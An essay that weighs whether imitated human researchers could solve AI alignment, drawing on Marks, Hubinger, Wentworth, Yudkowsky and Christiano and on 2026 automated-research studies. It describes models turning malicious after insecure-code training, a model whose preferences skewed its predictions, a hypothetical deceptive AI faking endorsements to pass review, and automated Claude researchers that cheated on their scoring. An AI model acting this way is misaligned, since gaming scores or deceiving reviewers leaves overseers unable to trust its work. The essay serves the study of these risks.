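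The theory explains some otherwise strange experiments. Researchers trained models to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests, and the models also began to express wishes to harm people or take over the world. Marks and colleagues suggest that training on an example works roughly like asking what sort of character would have written it. Suppose a model starts with a 99% probability that the Assistant is honest and a 1% probability that it is malicious, and that an honest assistant would insert a security hole unasked 1% of the time and a malicious one 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, after one such example the probability of malice is

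(0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.45

If the user had asked for insecure code, say for a security class, both kinds of assistant would usually have written it, and the example would be almost no evidence of malice. In experiments, changing the request this way did prevent the broader change in behaviour. The figures here are invented, and real training involves many small adjustments, but the example shows how identical code can have very different effects.

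Evidence from the networks' internal activity supports the idea that models reuse characters from pretraining. In GPT-4o, after training of this kind, researchers found a pattern that strongly controlled the bad behaviour and was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes similar patterns that control a model's character traits, though it describes shaping those traits as still more of an art than a science. In another study that Marks and colleagues cite, researchers found that a direction in the networks' activity separating the Assistant from other characters already existed before the later training.

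A model seems to have general traits, such as honesty, that carry over between tasks. This is encouraging for imitating human researchers, but bad traits could carry over too. If developers trained the model on papers in which scientists hid their negative results, its imitation of a researcher might become less honest about other things.

An AI researcher's character is also harder to specify than it seems. *LLMs roleplay characters*, a commentary on the theory, calls the Assistant a weird character. By its account, the major companies other than Anthropic made little effort to give the Assistant a coherent personality and left the network to infer what sort of person is always cheerful, helpful and careful about the company's image. Human alignment researchers are much better documented, but none has been in the position of a copy that knows it is an AI, has no lasting memory and works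 beside thousands of copies of itself. If the developers hide this from the character, it will reason from false beliefs about itself.

If the network is told that it is an AI, it may draw on what people have written about AIs. When Marks and colleagues began a private thought for Claude Opus 4 with words about hiding a secret goal, the model completed the goal as making paperclips, a standard example from writing about dangerous AI. They think it extremely implausible that the model's training had rewarded an interest in paperclips. An imitated alignment researcher that learns it is an AI could similarly pick up the role of a dangerous AI from the alignment literature it is supposed to continue.

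### Whether anything else has aims

None of this proves that the character is the only thing in the system with aims. Marks and colleagues describe several possibilities without committing to one. They call one of these the shoggoth view, after a fictional monster that people often draw wearing a friendly mask.

| View | What has aims | What a decent imitated researcher is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
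| Operating system | Only the characters | What the system will try to do |
| Router | The characters, plus a simple mechanism that chooses among them | What it will try to do while that character is in use |
| Unfaithful actor | Another humanlike character, who plays the researcher | Mainly the actor's skill |
| Shoggoth | The network itself, perhaps with alien goals | Very little |

The router is perhaps the most practical worry. Marks and colleagues give the example of a model trained to keep users engaged, which might learn to change characters whenever a user loses interest, even if no single character wants engagement. If developers rewarded imitated researchers for papers that reviewers liked, the model might learn to switch from a cautious character to a confident one when caution lowered its score. The system could then select for persuasive papers even if each imitated researcher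 were sincere.

A decent character can also gradually become corrupt during a story, as the main character does in the television series *Breaking Bad*, which Marks and colleagues mention. A network that predicts the whole story might make an honest researcher corrupt in the same way, although nothing in the researcher's personality at the start would reveal that this was coming.

Researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without the usual conversation formatting, and the model treated the request as text inside a programming notebook and continued the file. They take this as evidence against strong versions of the shoggoth view, which hold that the network has steady goals of its own, because such a network might be expected to show those goals outside conversations too.

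In the other case, they wrote a user's message that offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. Heads meant a probability question and tails a program for poisoning a city's water. The message broke off just before the result, so the model had to continue in the user's voice. It gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. Across 50 variants with different tasks and sides of the coin, it consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred. The base model it was trained from usually gave each side about 50%.

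The model's preferences had therefore affected a prediction about something outside the Assistant's control. The preference looks like the Assistant's own dislike of poisoning people, so it is only weak evidence of hidden alien goals. The effect would still be a problem in research, because even a decent character could make the predictor less accurate. When a model predicts how an experiment will come out, its prediction may lean towards a result that would lead to work its character prefers.

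Marks and colleagues don't think their observations settle much. They expect the character to matter mostly because of how training works. A pretrained network can already simulate many kinds of people who pursue goals, so training can produce a helpful assistant more easily by adapting this ability than by building a new one. They concede that reinforcement learning can create goal-directed systems from scratch, as it did with programs that learned chess and Go without human games. They also expect larger amounts of later training to leave more room for aims that don't belong to any character. But they hadn't noticed their theory becoming less useful during 2025, when developers greatly expanded that training.

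In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, posted in February 2026, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes argues that without new techniques, a future superintelligence would lie, cheat and steal whenever that served it, and wouldn't care whether anyone lived. He holds this view even though people and current language models behave more kindly. One reader of his post suggested an optimist could reply that systems built on human imitation might keep humanlike goals as reinforcement learning made them more capable. The reader noted that Byrnes doesn't expect language models with added reinforcement learning to reach superintelligence, and wouldn't consider them safe if they did.

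So Byrnes's prediction is mainly about a different kind of system from the plan's imitated researchers. It applies directly to them if developers train them with enough reinforcement learning to change what drives their behavior.

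## Whether an imitated researcher could find what researchers have not found

Suppose developers built an imitated researcher and had good reason to trust its motives. They would still need it to solve a problem that human researchers haven't solved. A faithful imitation of Ann, the researcher who sometimes writes a plus sign for a minus, would repeat her mistakes and get stuck where she would. If the system instead wrote something that neither Ann nor any other researcher could have written, imitation would no longer explain the output. The developers would then lose their reason for trusting the system, which was that Ann is decent and it writes what she would write.

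The output could still be correct and harmless, but the developers would need some other reason to believe so. In 2018 Yudkowsky worried about copies that differ from people by accident, whereas developers who want a superhuman insight need the copy to differ.

Researchers do find new things, though, so a faithful imitation could too. Charles Darwin hadn't thought of natural selection when he came home from his voyage on the *Beagle* in 1836. A perfect copy of him at that moment, with the same notes and books, would probably have thought of it within a few years. The dilemma therefore applies only to insights that the imitated people wouldn't reach in the time available. Whether a solution to alignment is one of these depends a lot on how good alignment researchers are.

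### A field that produces mostly noise

In items 38 to 41 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky harshly criticises the AI safety field, though he doesn't apply these criticisms to imitated researchers. In item 38, he says that almost everyone in the field works on problems where they can appear to succeed and publish a paper. He thinks the field couldn't recognise real progress, and that another billion dollars would buy mostly noise. He doesn't expect much from hiring geniuses from other fields either, because they made their names where people quickly find out which results are good, and they might not do as well without that feedback. In item 41, he says that a core alignment researcher has to be able to write his list from scratch, without prompting, and not just agree with it.

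If he is right, a predictor trained on the field's papers would mostly write more of the same. Suppose that 1% of alignment papers make real progress. A faithful predictor asked for an alignment paper would then write a good one about 1% of the time. Developers could try to improve on this by conditioning on a sign of quality, such as a prize. If the field gives prizes to 20% of papers whether or not they make progress, the prize carries no information and the share stays at 1%. If it gives them to 60% of the good papers and 20% of the others, the share of good papers among the prizewinners is

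(0.01 × 0.6) / (0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.2) ≈ 0.03

Yudkowsky's claim that the field can't recognise progress is more damaging than his claim that progress is rare. If the field had good judges, developers could remove most of the noise by adding more signs of approval.

They could also condition on a particular author. Yudkowsky is the obvious choice by his own account, since he says that only one person could have written the list. But he hadn't solved alignment either, so a faithful copy of him would presumably be better at finding flaws in other people's plans than at writing a plan that works.

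These items are one participant's judgment of his colleagues, and he gives little evidence that an outsider could check. The LessWrong member lc declined to assess them in *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, an item-by-item reappraisal, citing a lack of experience in the field. A reader who rejects the judgment can expect faithful copies to make about as much progress as human researchers do, while one who accepts it will want to imitate better researchers than any alive today.

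### Asking for a text from the future

A faithful predictor also copies people's ignorance, so where a researcher would write that nobody knows the answer, it predicts those words even if the network could have worked the answer out. A LessWrong commenter suggested some easy remedies. Before training, developers could replace statements that we don't yet know something with statements that a more advanced textbook covers it. Or they could start the text with the letterhead of a university press release announcing the discovery. The same method might produce the textbook from a hundred years in the future that Yudkowsky wishes we had.

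Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) examined this idea at length in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, using alignment research as their main example. They assume that an advanced language model predicts the world, not just one author at a time, because what people write depends on what is happening around them. They compare the training data to the view from a camera. Some events in the world lead to text on the internet, developers collect and filter some of that text, and the model learns to predict what remains.

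When developers give such a model an opening, it has to infer which state of the world most likely led to that text and predict what else would appear in that world. Hubinger and colleagues use Hubinger himself as an example. Given a text saying that he has left the San Francisco Bay Area, a model with little information about him might infer that he went home to his family. A model with the information that he grew up in the Bay Area might instead infer that there was an earthquake. Developers choose the observation but not its explanation, so they can't condition on somebody having solved alignment, only on a text that claims to solve it.

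The researchers tried a simple version with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there was unfortunately no single solution. This was a sensible prediction, since a real paper with that title probably wouldn't contain a full solution. When they added "ARC Technical Report" to the title, referring to Christiano's Alignment Research Center, the model produced text claiming a full solution and describing in general terms what the report would cover. They couldn't tell whether this was the best it could produce. A far more capable model could fail in the same way, because the title only makes it likely that the text will claim success.

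Putting a future date in the prompt may not help much either. All the training text comes from the past, so the model may predict what somebody today would write while pretending to live in 2050. GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" for the real present even when the researchers told it otherwise. A related model often judged newspaper articles dated after 2022 to be fake. This evidence is weak, because the model could call an article fake when it was dated 2050 and authentic when it was dated 2100, and it also accepted a report of snow in New York in July. Developers could train a model on documents in order of date, or label each document with its true date and web address. Hubinger and colleagues think this kind of training would quite likely produce real predictions of the future.

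Suppose it does, and the developers give the model the title page of a textbook that claims to solve alignment. In this invented example, the model estimates that out of every 20 such pages, 10 come from fiction or jokes, such as an April Fools' post, 7 from researchers who wrongly think they have succeeded, 2 from researchers who have succeeded, and 1 from a deceptive AI promoting a bad solution. The developers then add endorsements from respected researchers and detailed technical reviews. The model multiplies each share by the chance that a book from that source would get these endorsements and reviews, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

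| Who wrote the textbook | Share at first | Chance of the endorsements | Share after them | Share after a second set, equally strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers who solved alignment | 10% | 40% | 40% | 28% |
| Researchers who are mistaken | 35% | 4% | 14% | 1% |
| Authors of fiction or jokes | 50% | 0.1% | 0.5% | about 0% |
| A deceptive AI | 5% | 90% | 45% | 71% |

The first set of endorsements almost rules out fiction and makes a real solution four times as likely. But it also makes the deceptive AI nine times as likely, because a sufficiently capable AI could fake endorsements more reliably than honest researchers could earn them. The second set lowers the chance of a real solution.

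Hubinger and colleagues therefore consider fiction a minor problem, which more evidence can usually solve. They also consider some other failures minor, such as the model noticing that the title page is a prompt and continuing it with whatever the developers would have written in a longer prompt. They think companies will have to fix that anyway to sell a useful product. But they consider the AI author a major problem.

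### When the likeliest author is an AI

The better the text developers ask for, the more likely an AI wrote it. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to asking for an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990 the players would probably have been brilliant people, but by 2022 they would almost certainly have been programs. Hubinger and colleagues also had a version of GPT-3.5 write an article about the future of AI, and the model credited "an AI writer" at the end. When they asked for the author at the top of the page instead, it named "Sophia". The model may have treated the article it had written as evidence about the author, although later training might also have taught it to call itself an AI.

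A good predictor only has to treat the deceptive AI as possible. The AI doesn't have to exist, or to have written anything in the training data. The predictor doesn't have to be superintelligent either. Hubinger and colleagues ask readers to imagine a human researcher who tries as hard as possible to write what a malign superintelligence would write. Nobody should trust that researcher's papers, even though the researcher is only human. The comparison shows why the text would be untrustworthy, but not how harmful it would be. A predictor of modest ability would produce a modest deception, which people might well notice.

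If the predictor assigns a low probability to misaligned AIs in the future, developers can ask for texts from that future fairly safely, but people would probably have been all right without the texts. If it assigns a high probability, the method is dangerous just when people need it. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the method does not reduce the overall risk unless developers find a way around this problem.

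They consider several scenarios. Developers could describe a world in which nobody is building advanced AI. They might add news reports that a disaster has destroyed the chip factories, or that a nuclear war has set civilisation back but left enough alignment researchers alive to continue for a long time. But the predictor may already assign some probability to there being a superintelligent AI that could fake the reports. Suppose this probability is 1 in 1,000, and the probability of the disaster is 1 in 10,000. If the AI would be sure to fake the reports, it is ten times as likely as the disaster to be the explanation for them. So developers can't safely condition on anything less probable than an AI that is already in control.

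Training only on old text would lower this limit, since a hidden superintelligence was less plausible in the past, but it would also discard a lot of useful text. With a cutoff of 1930, for example, the model would be unlikely to predict an AI author, but its training data would include nothing about machine learning. Developers could instead keep recent text and remove everything that AIs wrote, hoping the model learns never to predict an AI author. This fails if some AI text gets through, and a deceptive AI could also persuade people to write text of its choosing.

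Another approach is to accept that an AI may be the author and make it more likely that the AI is aligned. The developers could describe a world where the leading companies had agreed to build AI by some safe method and tested it heavily. But they would have to know which method was safe, and if they did, they might as well use it themselves. They could also ask how to condition a predictor safely instead of how to solve alignment, since it is more plausible that people would find that out. But the imitated researchers might reply that there is no safe way, and by then the developers would have spent years building the predictor.

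Developers could also divide the research into short pieces and have the model predict each one separately, so that no piece requires predicting far into the future. But each prediction adds another chance of a bad one. If each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of coming from a deceptive AI, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 predictions does. The pieces also couldn't build on one another, because a model given a year of research that appeared overnight would predict that something unusual had produced it.

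Predicting the future causes a further problem if people act on the predictions. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a fall in share prices, and the prediction leads people to sell, which makes prices fall. A model that took account of its own influence might choose self-fulfilling predictions. It would then favour worlds that are easy to predict, which aren't generally good ones, because dead people are more predictable than living ones. To avoid this, Hubinger and colleagues think developers would probably have to condition on a world without powerful AI, but that brings back the problem of faked evidence.

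Their last suggestion is to ask for less. Developers could write a series of openings, each describing a less likely achievement than the one before, and stop when the answers no longer improve, since going further would only add risk. Hubinger and colleagues hope that careful conditioning could safely get work up to the level of the best group of people imaginable. Beyond that, they think the request practically guarantees that the model will predict an AI. This is close to the original dilemma, but it leaves a lot of room between what researchers have done so far and what people could do at their best, and Darwin's discovery was once in that range.

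### How much help imitation can give

The alignment researcher John Wentworth made a similar argument in 2022. He considers imitating alignment researchers the best of the simple ideas for solving alignment, because the imitations should do no worse than the researchers would have. But he thinks the idea's supporters confuse simulating a researcher with predicting a text. If people could upload Wentworth's mind, he could work for decades in a quiet simulated office where no AI was about to take over. But a language model that predicts his posts from 2050 has to predict our own world in 2050.

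If a model asked for a researcher's post from 2050 can't generalize far from its training data, it will repeat things he has already written. If it generalizes very well and predicts that AI will take over before then, it will produce what a superhuman AI would write under his name. Nobody knows how wide a range of generalization ability would avoid both failures. Asking for a post from the near future is at least safer than asking for one from decades ahead.

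Wentworth measures how much help people need in bits. If the predictor assigns humanity a probability p of surviving advanced AI, the shortfall is −log₂ p, which is 5 bits for a chance of 1 in 32 and about 20 bits for 1 in a million. If imitation could safely supply 3 bits, it would multiply the chance by eight, raising 1 in 32 to 1 in 4 but 1 in a million only to 1 in 125,000.

Very low odds also make it harder to describe the world that developers want. They might somehow get the model to assume that AI doesn't take over. But if the chance of AI not taking over were only 1 in a million, the most likely explanations would be disasters such as an asteroid impact or a nuclear war. Hardly any worlds with such disasters would contain researchers working in peace for thirty years.

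These odds are the predictor's estimates, so the argument is strongest if the pessimism of *AGI Ruin* is correct and the estimates reflect it. If a well-informed predictor rated it likely that people would solve alignment, developers could ask it for the solution fairly safely and get it sooner.

One reader objected that an improbable world doesn't have to be a strange one. Any exact record of a month's weather is extremely improbable, but nobody finds it suspicious. So developers could condition on a series of ordinary wet and dry days that changed the turnout in a few elections and brought in politicians who regulate AI strictly. But a good predictor might infer that somebody arranged such convenient weather. Tossing ten coins has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving all heads, but anyone who finds ten coins on a table all showing heads will assume that somebody arranged them.

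Another reader suggested keeping the imitated researcher in the present. The researcher would wake up repeatedly on about the same date, with notes on all the earlier work but no memory of it. Developers could occasionally ask the real researcher a question to check that the predictions were still accurate. This avoids predicting a distant future, but it is open to the objection about research that appears overnight, because the notes would soon contain more work than anyone could have done by that date.

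Wentworth would still use the method if models reached human level next month and nobody could delay their release. He would ask for alignment research dated slightly in the future and read it before asking for more, in case it contained a warning.

### Combining what people already know

A more optimistic reply, which doesn't depend on texts from the future, is that some discoveries only require combining facts that people already have. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers connected Raynaud's disease, which restricts blood flow to the fingers, with unusually thick blood. Papers in a different set of journals reported that fish oil makes blood thinner. He suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

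A model trained on a whole field should be good at combining findings from different papers. A collection of 100,000 papers contains about five billion pairs, far more than people could consider. Like the model that combined facts from two simulated experts, such a model seems to avoid the dilemma, because it goes beyond any individual researcher while using only what researchers know.

Combining researchers' findings doesn't completely avoid the problem of trust. Two chemists may each publish a harmless fact, and together the facts may explain how to make a poison. The chemists' decency isn't a reason to trust the combination, since neither of them chose it.

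Recombination also can't supply a fact that nobody has. Suppose a solution depends on how an AI far more capable than people would behave after a certain kind of training. Nobody has built such an AI, so no set of papers contains the answer. A model could predict the behavior, perhaps very well, but people would have to test the prediction.

In mathematics it is harder to say when a piece is missing. Theorems follow from axioms that people already have, so one could describe any proof as a combination of known steps. But if there are 100 known steps to choose from at each point, a ten-step proof is one of 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, possible sequences. Mathematicians find it because they can sense which steps are worth trying. A long argument takes far more of this judgement than pairing two facts does. If Yudkowsky is right about the alignment field, a model of its researchers wouldn't learn much of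 this judgement from them.

An example in *AGI Ruin* shows how simple the missing idea might be. Yudkowsky compares today's alignment methods to the sigmoid, a function that the units in most neural networks applied to their inputs in the first decades of the field. During training, a signal travels back through the layers, and each sigmoid multiplies it by the function's slope, which is never more than 0.25. Ignoring other factors, ten layers would shrink the signal to at most 0.25¹⁰, or about a millionth of its size. Researchers later switched to ReLU, which returns x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Its slope is 1 for every positive input, so units with positive inputs don't shrink the signal.

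Researchers took decades to discover, test and adopt ReLU, although a schoolchild can understand the formula. If the solution to alignment is similarly simple, a model that recombines what people know might easily include it in a list of a hundred suggestions, but somebody would still have to pick it out. With ReLU, people could train networks and see which ones worked, whereas Yudkowsky expects that there will be no second try with a dangerously capable AI.

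### Looking for new ideas in models' work

Mathematicians can check a proof whoever wrote it, so mathematics is one of the easier places to look for new ideas from models. In one recent mathematics paper, the human authors report that an early version of GPT-5.5 Pro assisted with the first proof of one theorem and that GPT-5.4 Pro helped to prove another. They used the models' proofs as starting points where appropriate and took responsibility for the final versions. Models have therefore contributed to new results, but developers train these models with reinforcement learning as well as imitation. Proving a theorem is also different from coming up with the concept that makes it worth stating.

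People who follow alignment closely disagree about whether models can do conceptual alignment research. In the comments on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, one participant called the models of April 2026 really bad at conceptual research of any kind. Another thought that automated safety research had already produced stronger published results than automated capabilities research, citing one project that found state-of-the-art methods of attacking language models and another on using weak models to train stronger ones. The same discussion included a remark that these aren't central examples of the work needed to align a superintelligence.

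More measurements might not settle this. Experts could rate ideas from models and from people without knowing which were which, but if Yudkowsky is right that the field can't recognise progress, a high rating would only show that a model can write what the field likes. Experiments with models trained on old text avoid this problem because we now know which ideas of the 1930s turned out to be right, whereas nobody has a list of the right ideas in alignment to check a model's suggestions against.

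## Whether speed, numbers and checking can replace superhuman insight

A field can get more research done without wiser researchers if it adds people, gives them longer to think, and gets better at rejecting bad work. Supporters of imitating human researchers can therefore accept that a faithful copy has no more insight than the person it copies, and still expect many fast copies to find in a year what the field would otherwise find too late.

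### Ten thousand researcher-years

Suppose developers run 1,000 copies of a competent alignment researcher for a year, each working ten times as fast as a person. Together the copies do 10,000 researcher-years of work, which would take a field of 500 people 20 years.

Christiano makes a general version of this argument in the second half of point 22 in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. Yudkowsky expects advanced AI to understand many things that people don't. Christiano thinks speed and low cost will probably let AIs transform the world well before they need that kind of understanding, and that they may still be worse than people in many important ways at that point.

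Christiano originally added that such systems would make human contributions to alignment obsolete. A commenter called this a high bar and wasn't confident that AIs would meet it before their understanding became superhuman. Christiano agreed that the claim was wrong and retracted it. He still thought the systems might contribute a lot compared with people, but expected people to keep adding something because the two would have different strengths. If so, the copies are more like an enormous staff than a replacement for the field, and they may often have to wait for the few people who can do what they can't.

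In point 7, Christiano expects AIs to start helping with alignment before they are catastrophically dangerous. They would suggest ideas, notice problems with them and propose changes, though only in a small way at first. He thinks that by the time AIs can double the pace of AI research, they could also greatly speed up alignment research. He grants that this doesn't remove the problem, since it isn't obvious why AIs would solve alignment if people can't. He claims that AI brings forward both dangerous systems and alignment research.

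If AI speeds up alignment research and the rest of AI research equally, it doesn't change whether dangerous AI or a solution to alignment comes first. Suppose that at the present pace dangerous AI is 10 years away and a solution is 15. If AI triples the pace of both, dangerous AI arrives after 3.3 years and the solution after 5. For the solution to arrive in time, alignment research would have to speed up at least one and a half times as much as the rest of AI research. An alignment researcher who reviewed Christiano's list thought alignment research might speed up less. Success may be much easier to define exactly in other AI research than in alignment, which makes training data easier to produce.

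The figure of 10,000 researcher-years also holds only if the copies never wait for anything. If a human project takes eight weeks of thinking and two weeks of running experiments, a copy that thinks ten times as fast finishes in 2.8 weeks, which is only 3.6 times as fast. Running more copies doesn't shorten the wait, and each copy needs chips for its own experiments.

Some problems also need one mind to work on them for a long time. Einstein took about eight years to get from his first idea about gravity to general relativity, and eight physicists working for a year each might not have got there. Speed helps more than numbers here, because a copy running at ten times human speed can follow one line of thought for ten years' worth of work in one year.

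Christiano himself has doubts about how much extra thinking can achieve. In a footnote, he says that most known methods for training an AI to answer questions people can't answer seem to work only for questions people could answer with much more computing power. He adds that this doesn't always seem good enough.

Yudkowsky doesn't dismiss speed either. In a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he listed some desperate measures that might save humanity, including scanning human brains and running the simulated people faster. He called this quite dangerous, but not as lethal as AI. This suggests that he objects less to fast researchers than to getting them from a predictor and relying on people to judge what it writes.

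### Whether people could check the work

In point 19, Christiano says that in practical research and development, checking is much easier than inventing "in virtually every domain". A Sudoku grid, for example, may take an hour to fill in but only a minute to check. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky is probably wrong, and clearly overconfident, to deny that people could check an AI's contributions to alignment research. If Christiano is right, it matters less that most of the copies' work is poor, because people can pick out the good work.

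Yudkowsky denies that speed, numbers and checking can replace superhuman insight. His argument begins with item 7 of AGI Ruin, where he says that nobody has named an act weak enough for a safe AI to perform and strong enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. If people already knew how to perform such an act, they wouldn't have to wait for AI, so the AI has to work out something that people couldn't.

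In items 28 to 30, Yudkowsky argues that people couldn't safely check a powerful AI's outputs. The AI considers options that would never occur to them. Its outputs also take effect in a world that nobody fully understands, so reading a plan doesn't reveal everything it will do. If people could trace every effect of an AI's plan in advance, he says, the AI would have to be much weaker than they are in that domain. He concludes that no output is both checkable by people and powerful enough to save the world.

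People can sometimes check work they couldn't have produced. A machine that could factor a 600-digit number would do something nobody can do today, but anyone with a computer could check its answer by multiplying. Yudkowsky's argument also depends on the claim that alignment isn't like factoring in this respect, which he defended in the interview with Patel.

Yudkowsky told Patel that checking is easier than inventing in most domains because people can try a thing and see whether it works, or because they know what makes an answer good. Neither applies to a method for aligning a superintelligence. People could test the method on a weaker system, but Yudkowsky says that a system too weak to kill anyone doesn't behave like one that can. He compared such a test to a stranger asking for all your money and showing you a toy model that supposedly works just like his investment strategy.

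Patel suggested asking the AI for a mathematical proof that its method works. Yudkowsky answered that anyone who could state the right theorem would already have almost solved alignment. If the AI supplied the theorem too, people would have to trust its informal explanation of what the theorem means. For example, an AI might prove that a system never takes an action with a harm score above 0.01. Even if the proof were flawless, people would still have to judge whether the harm score counts everything that could hurt them.

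Christiano concedes part of this in his list of agreements. He says that people usually settle hard disagreements about methods by seeing what works, but that some of the highest-level questions in alignment will depend unusually heavily on careful reasoning. This weakens his appeal to ordinary research and development. Engineers can judge bridge designs partly because earlier bridges fell down, but nobody can learn from a superintelligence that kills everyone. Christiano still thinks people can learn a lot from failures in weaker systems.

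Items 28 to 30 apply better to a superintelligence than to an imitated researcher, because they assume an AI that is smarter than its reviewers. A faithful copy of a researcher is only as smart as the researcher's colleagues, who already review one another's papers. But Yudkowsky adds in item 30 that people couldn't be sure of catching an unaligned human as clever as themselves who was trying to fool them. Checking a copy's work is therefore much easier for people who already have good reason to trust the copy, and such reasons are hard to find because a predictor is different from the character it imitates.

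The LessWrong member who reviewed AGI Ruin in 2026 thought that item 30 was wrong about current models. The models were much better than the reviewer at finding security flaws in software, because they could read a program's entire code and test dozens of unusual cases overnight. But the reviewer would have understood nearly everything they did if they had explained it. This is a good example of Christiano's point, since the models did better through speed and thoroughness, without using ideas that people couldn't follow.

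A commenter answered that people might understand a powerful plan in principle and still not have time to check it. For example, if an AI designed tiny machines to destroy GPUs, people might need months or years to make sure that the machines wouldn't also attack people or the AI's off switch. If so, people could check some powerful outputs, but checking could use up the time that fast researchers had saved.

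### One real advance in a thousand

Even good reviewers can accept mostly bad work if good work is rare. Suppose one in every 1,000 outputs from the copies is a real advance, and reviewers accept 90% of the real advances and 5% of everything else. Out of 100,000 outputs, they would accept 90 of the 100 real advances and 4,995 of the other 99,900 outputs, so fewer than 2% of the outputs they accept would be real advances.

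In general, let p be the share of outputs that are real advances, a the share of those that reviewers accept, and b the share of the rest that they accept. Then

share of accepted outputs that are real = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

When p is small, almost everything depends on b, the rate at which reviewers accept bad work.

| Review of 100,000 outputs | Real advances accepted | Others accepted | Share real |
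|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 90% of real advances, 5% of the rest | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| Accepts all real advances, 5% of the rest | 100 | 4,995 | 2.0% |
| Accepts 90% and 1% | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| Accepts 90% and 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Two independent reviews at 90% and 5% | 81 | 250 | 24% |
| Three independent reviews at 90% and 5% | 73 | 12 | 85% |

Three ordinary reviews in a row do better than one extremely strict review only if each reviewer makes different mistakes. Suppose that 1% of the bad outputs contain an error that no reviewer can see. Those 999 outputs pass every review, so the share of real advances among the outputs that pass never reaches 7%, however many reviews the developers add.

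Yudkowsky gave Patel a reason to expect such shared errors in alignment. He said that he and Christiano make claims, people argue about them, and nobody can work out who is right. If the field's best-known arguments stay unsettled for years, additional reviewers from the same field may not add much. Yudkowsky made an exception for interpretability, where he thinks people can see results and check that they are good, and suggested offering $100 billion in prizes for it.

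Reviewers would also have a lot to read. If each researcher-year produces three papers, 10,000 researcher-years produce 30,000. A reviewer who spends two days on each paper and works 220 days a year can review 110 papers, so reviewing every paper once would take about 270 reviewers working for a year. Three independent reviews of each paper would take three times as many reviewers, or fewer if papers rejected in the first review were not reviewed again.

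AIs could do some of this reviewing. In point 24, Christiano suggests searching for an AI that raises compelling objections to other AIs' proposals. Its training would reward strong objections, so people wouldn't have to rely on it wanting to help them. A good objection can point people to one step to check, which saves them a long search for the mistake. The alignment researcher who reviewed his list agreed that checking is easier than inventing, but doubted that people can always check an argument in small pieces. Readers may have to learn a new way of thinking to follow an informal argument, and they can't learn it from one step.

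Reviewers who select the most convincing work can also make the remaining mistakes harder to find. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that this happens in training, because when developers reward an AI for work that people approve of, the mistakes that survive are the ones people tend to miss.

Pure imitation avoids this kind of training, but selecting the 5,085 outputs that reviewers approve out of 100,000 has a similar effect. All 4,995 bad outputs in the selection fooled a reviewer. The effect is weaker than with training because selection doesn't change the copies themselves.

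### What automated researchers did in 2026

By 2026, researchers could test some of these hopes on working systems. Developers had trained those systems with reinforcement learning as well as imitation, so the results are more direct evidence about whether AI can help with alignment research than about whether imitating people is enough.

Anthropic ran one of the first large tests on a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. A weak model labels training examples for a stronger one, much as people might one day have to supervise an AI more capable than themselves. The aim is to get the strong model to use its full ability despite the weak teacher's mistakes. Researchers measure success as

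performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's best possible score − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60% and the student could reach 80% with perfect labels, a student that scores 70% has recovered half the gap.

Two human researchers spent seven days improving four promising methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*. AI researchers then worked for five more days, or 800 hours in total, and recovered 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the AI researchers were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each had a workspace and a vague starting direction, and they shared a forum and a server that scored their attempts.

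This is a striking success for speed and low cost, but The Decoder also reports that the gains vanished in production. Anthropic says that the copies cheated on the scoring in ways it hadn't anticipated. It considers automated research already practical where an outcome can be graded. It says the bottleneck is now designing measures that AIs can improve without merely overfitting to them, and this shifts the difficulty from finding ideas to judging them.

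*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a larger study designed to make the score harder to exploit. Automated researchers worked on ten known problems, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions, and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each problem, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each attempt used about half an hour of training on one chip.

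Each benchmark score was the fraction of the gap to a perfect result that a method closed. Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which lowers the score when progress is uneven. A method that closes 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 of the gap on three benchmarks averages 0.33 but has a geometric mean of 0.2, and a method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

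The methods generalised fairly well. For all ten problems, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the AIs had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Nearly all of these methods also reduced bad behaviour in simulated conversations.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety worked on seven of the problems. Each spent up to eight hours developing an idea for one problem. The AIs' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities.

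The comparison favours the AIs because only they could try again. The AIs' best score was also the highest of about 150, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. If 150 methods were equally good and chance typically shifted each score by 2 points, the top one would look about 5 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues therefore see a division of labour rather than a direct contest between AIs and people. In their view, people choose the benchmarks, AIs find promising methods and people refine them.

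The costs fit Christiano's argument well. An automated researcher cost about $4 an hour to run, while the people earned $150. At 2,000 hours a year, 10,000 researcher-years would cost $80 million for AIs and $3 billion for people, not counting chips for experiments. The AIs could waste a lot of effort and still cost less, though an hour of an AI's work isn't equivalent to an hour of a person's.

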